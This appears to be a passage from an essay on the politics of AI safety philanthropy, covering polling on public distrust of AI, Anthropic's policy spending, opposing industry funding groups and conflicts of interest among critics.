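Polls give little reason to think that donors created the wider distrust of AI, though donors may have made warnings about extinction more prominent. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Concern was equally high in Italy, where these donors have spent very little. People also have reasons for concern that are unrelated to philanthropy, such as losing their jobs or seeing faked videos.

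Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the accusation about small competitors by pointing out that the California safety law his company had supported exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good reply for that law, but Anthropic might still benefit from other rules it supports.

AI safety donors also have wealthy opponents. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Canelakes, Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Because both sides use AI wealth to influence policy, it is hard to object only to the safety donors, but the spending also supports the broader worry that a few rich people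 and companies have too much influence over AI policy.

Some of the criticism has little to do with research. Olson reports that a former White House official mocked a 2010 blog post in which Amodei compared the value of preventing an infant's death with that of preventing an adult's. The economist Elizabeth Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, objects that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy. Neither point shows that a particular safety study is wrong. A test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons should be judged by its methods, regardless of who paid for it.

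The attacks can still damage good research, because officials may ignore a study if they distrust its funder. Relying on a few donors makes this worse, since critics can connect a large part of the field to one couple. Publishing funding sources and having donors with different politics would give researchers some protection.

Government funding has the same weakness when officials have interests of their own. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept hundreds of technology investments while advising the White House. He denied wrongdoing, and the government had granted him ethics waivers. Those investments don't make his criticism of donors false, just as Moskovitz's former stake in Anthropic doesn't make the research he funds wrong. However, the waivers were public, so reporters could compare his role with his investments. Private donors have no general duty to publish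 anything similar.
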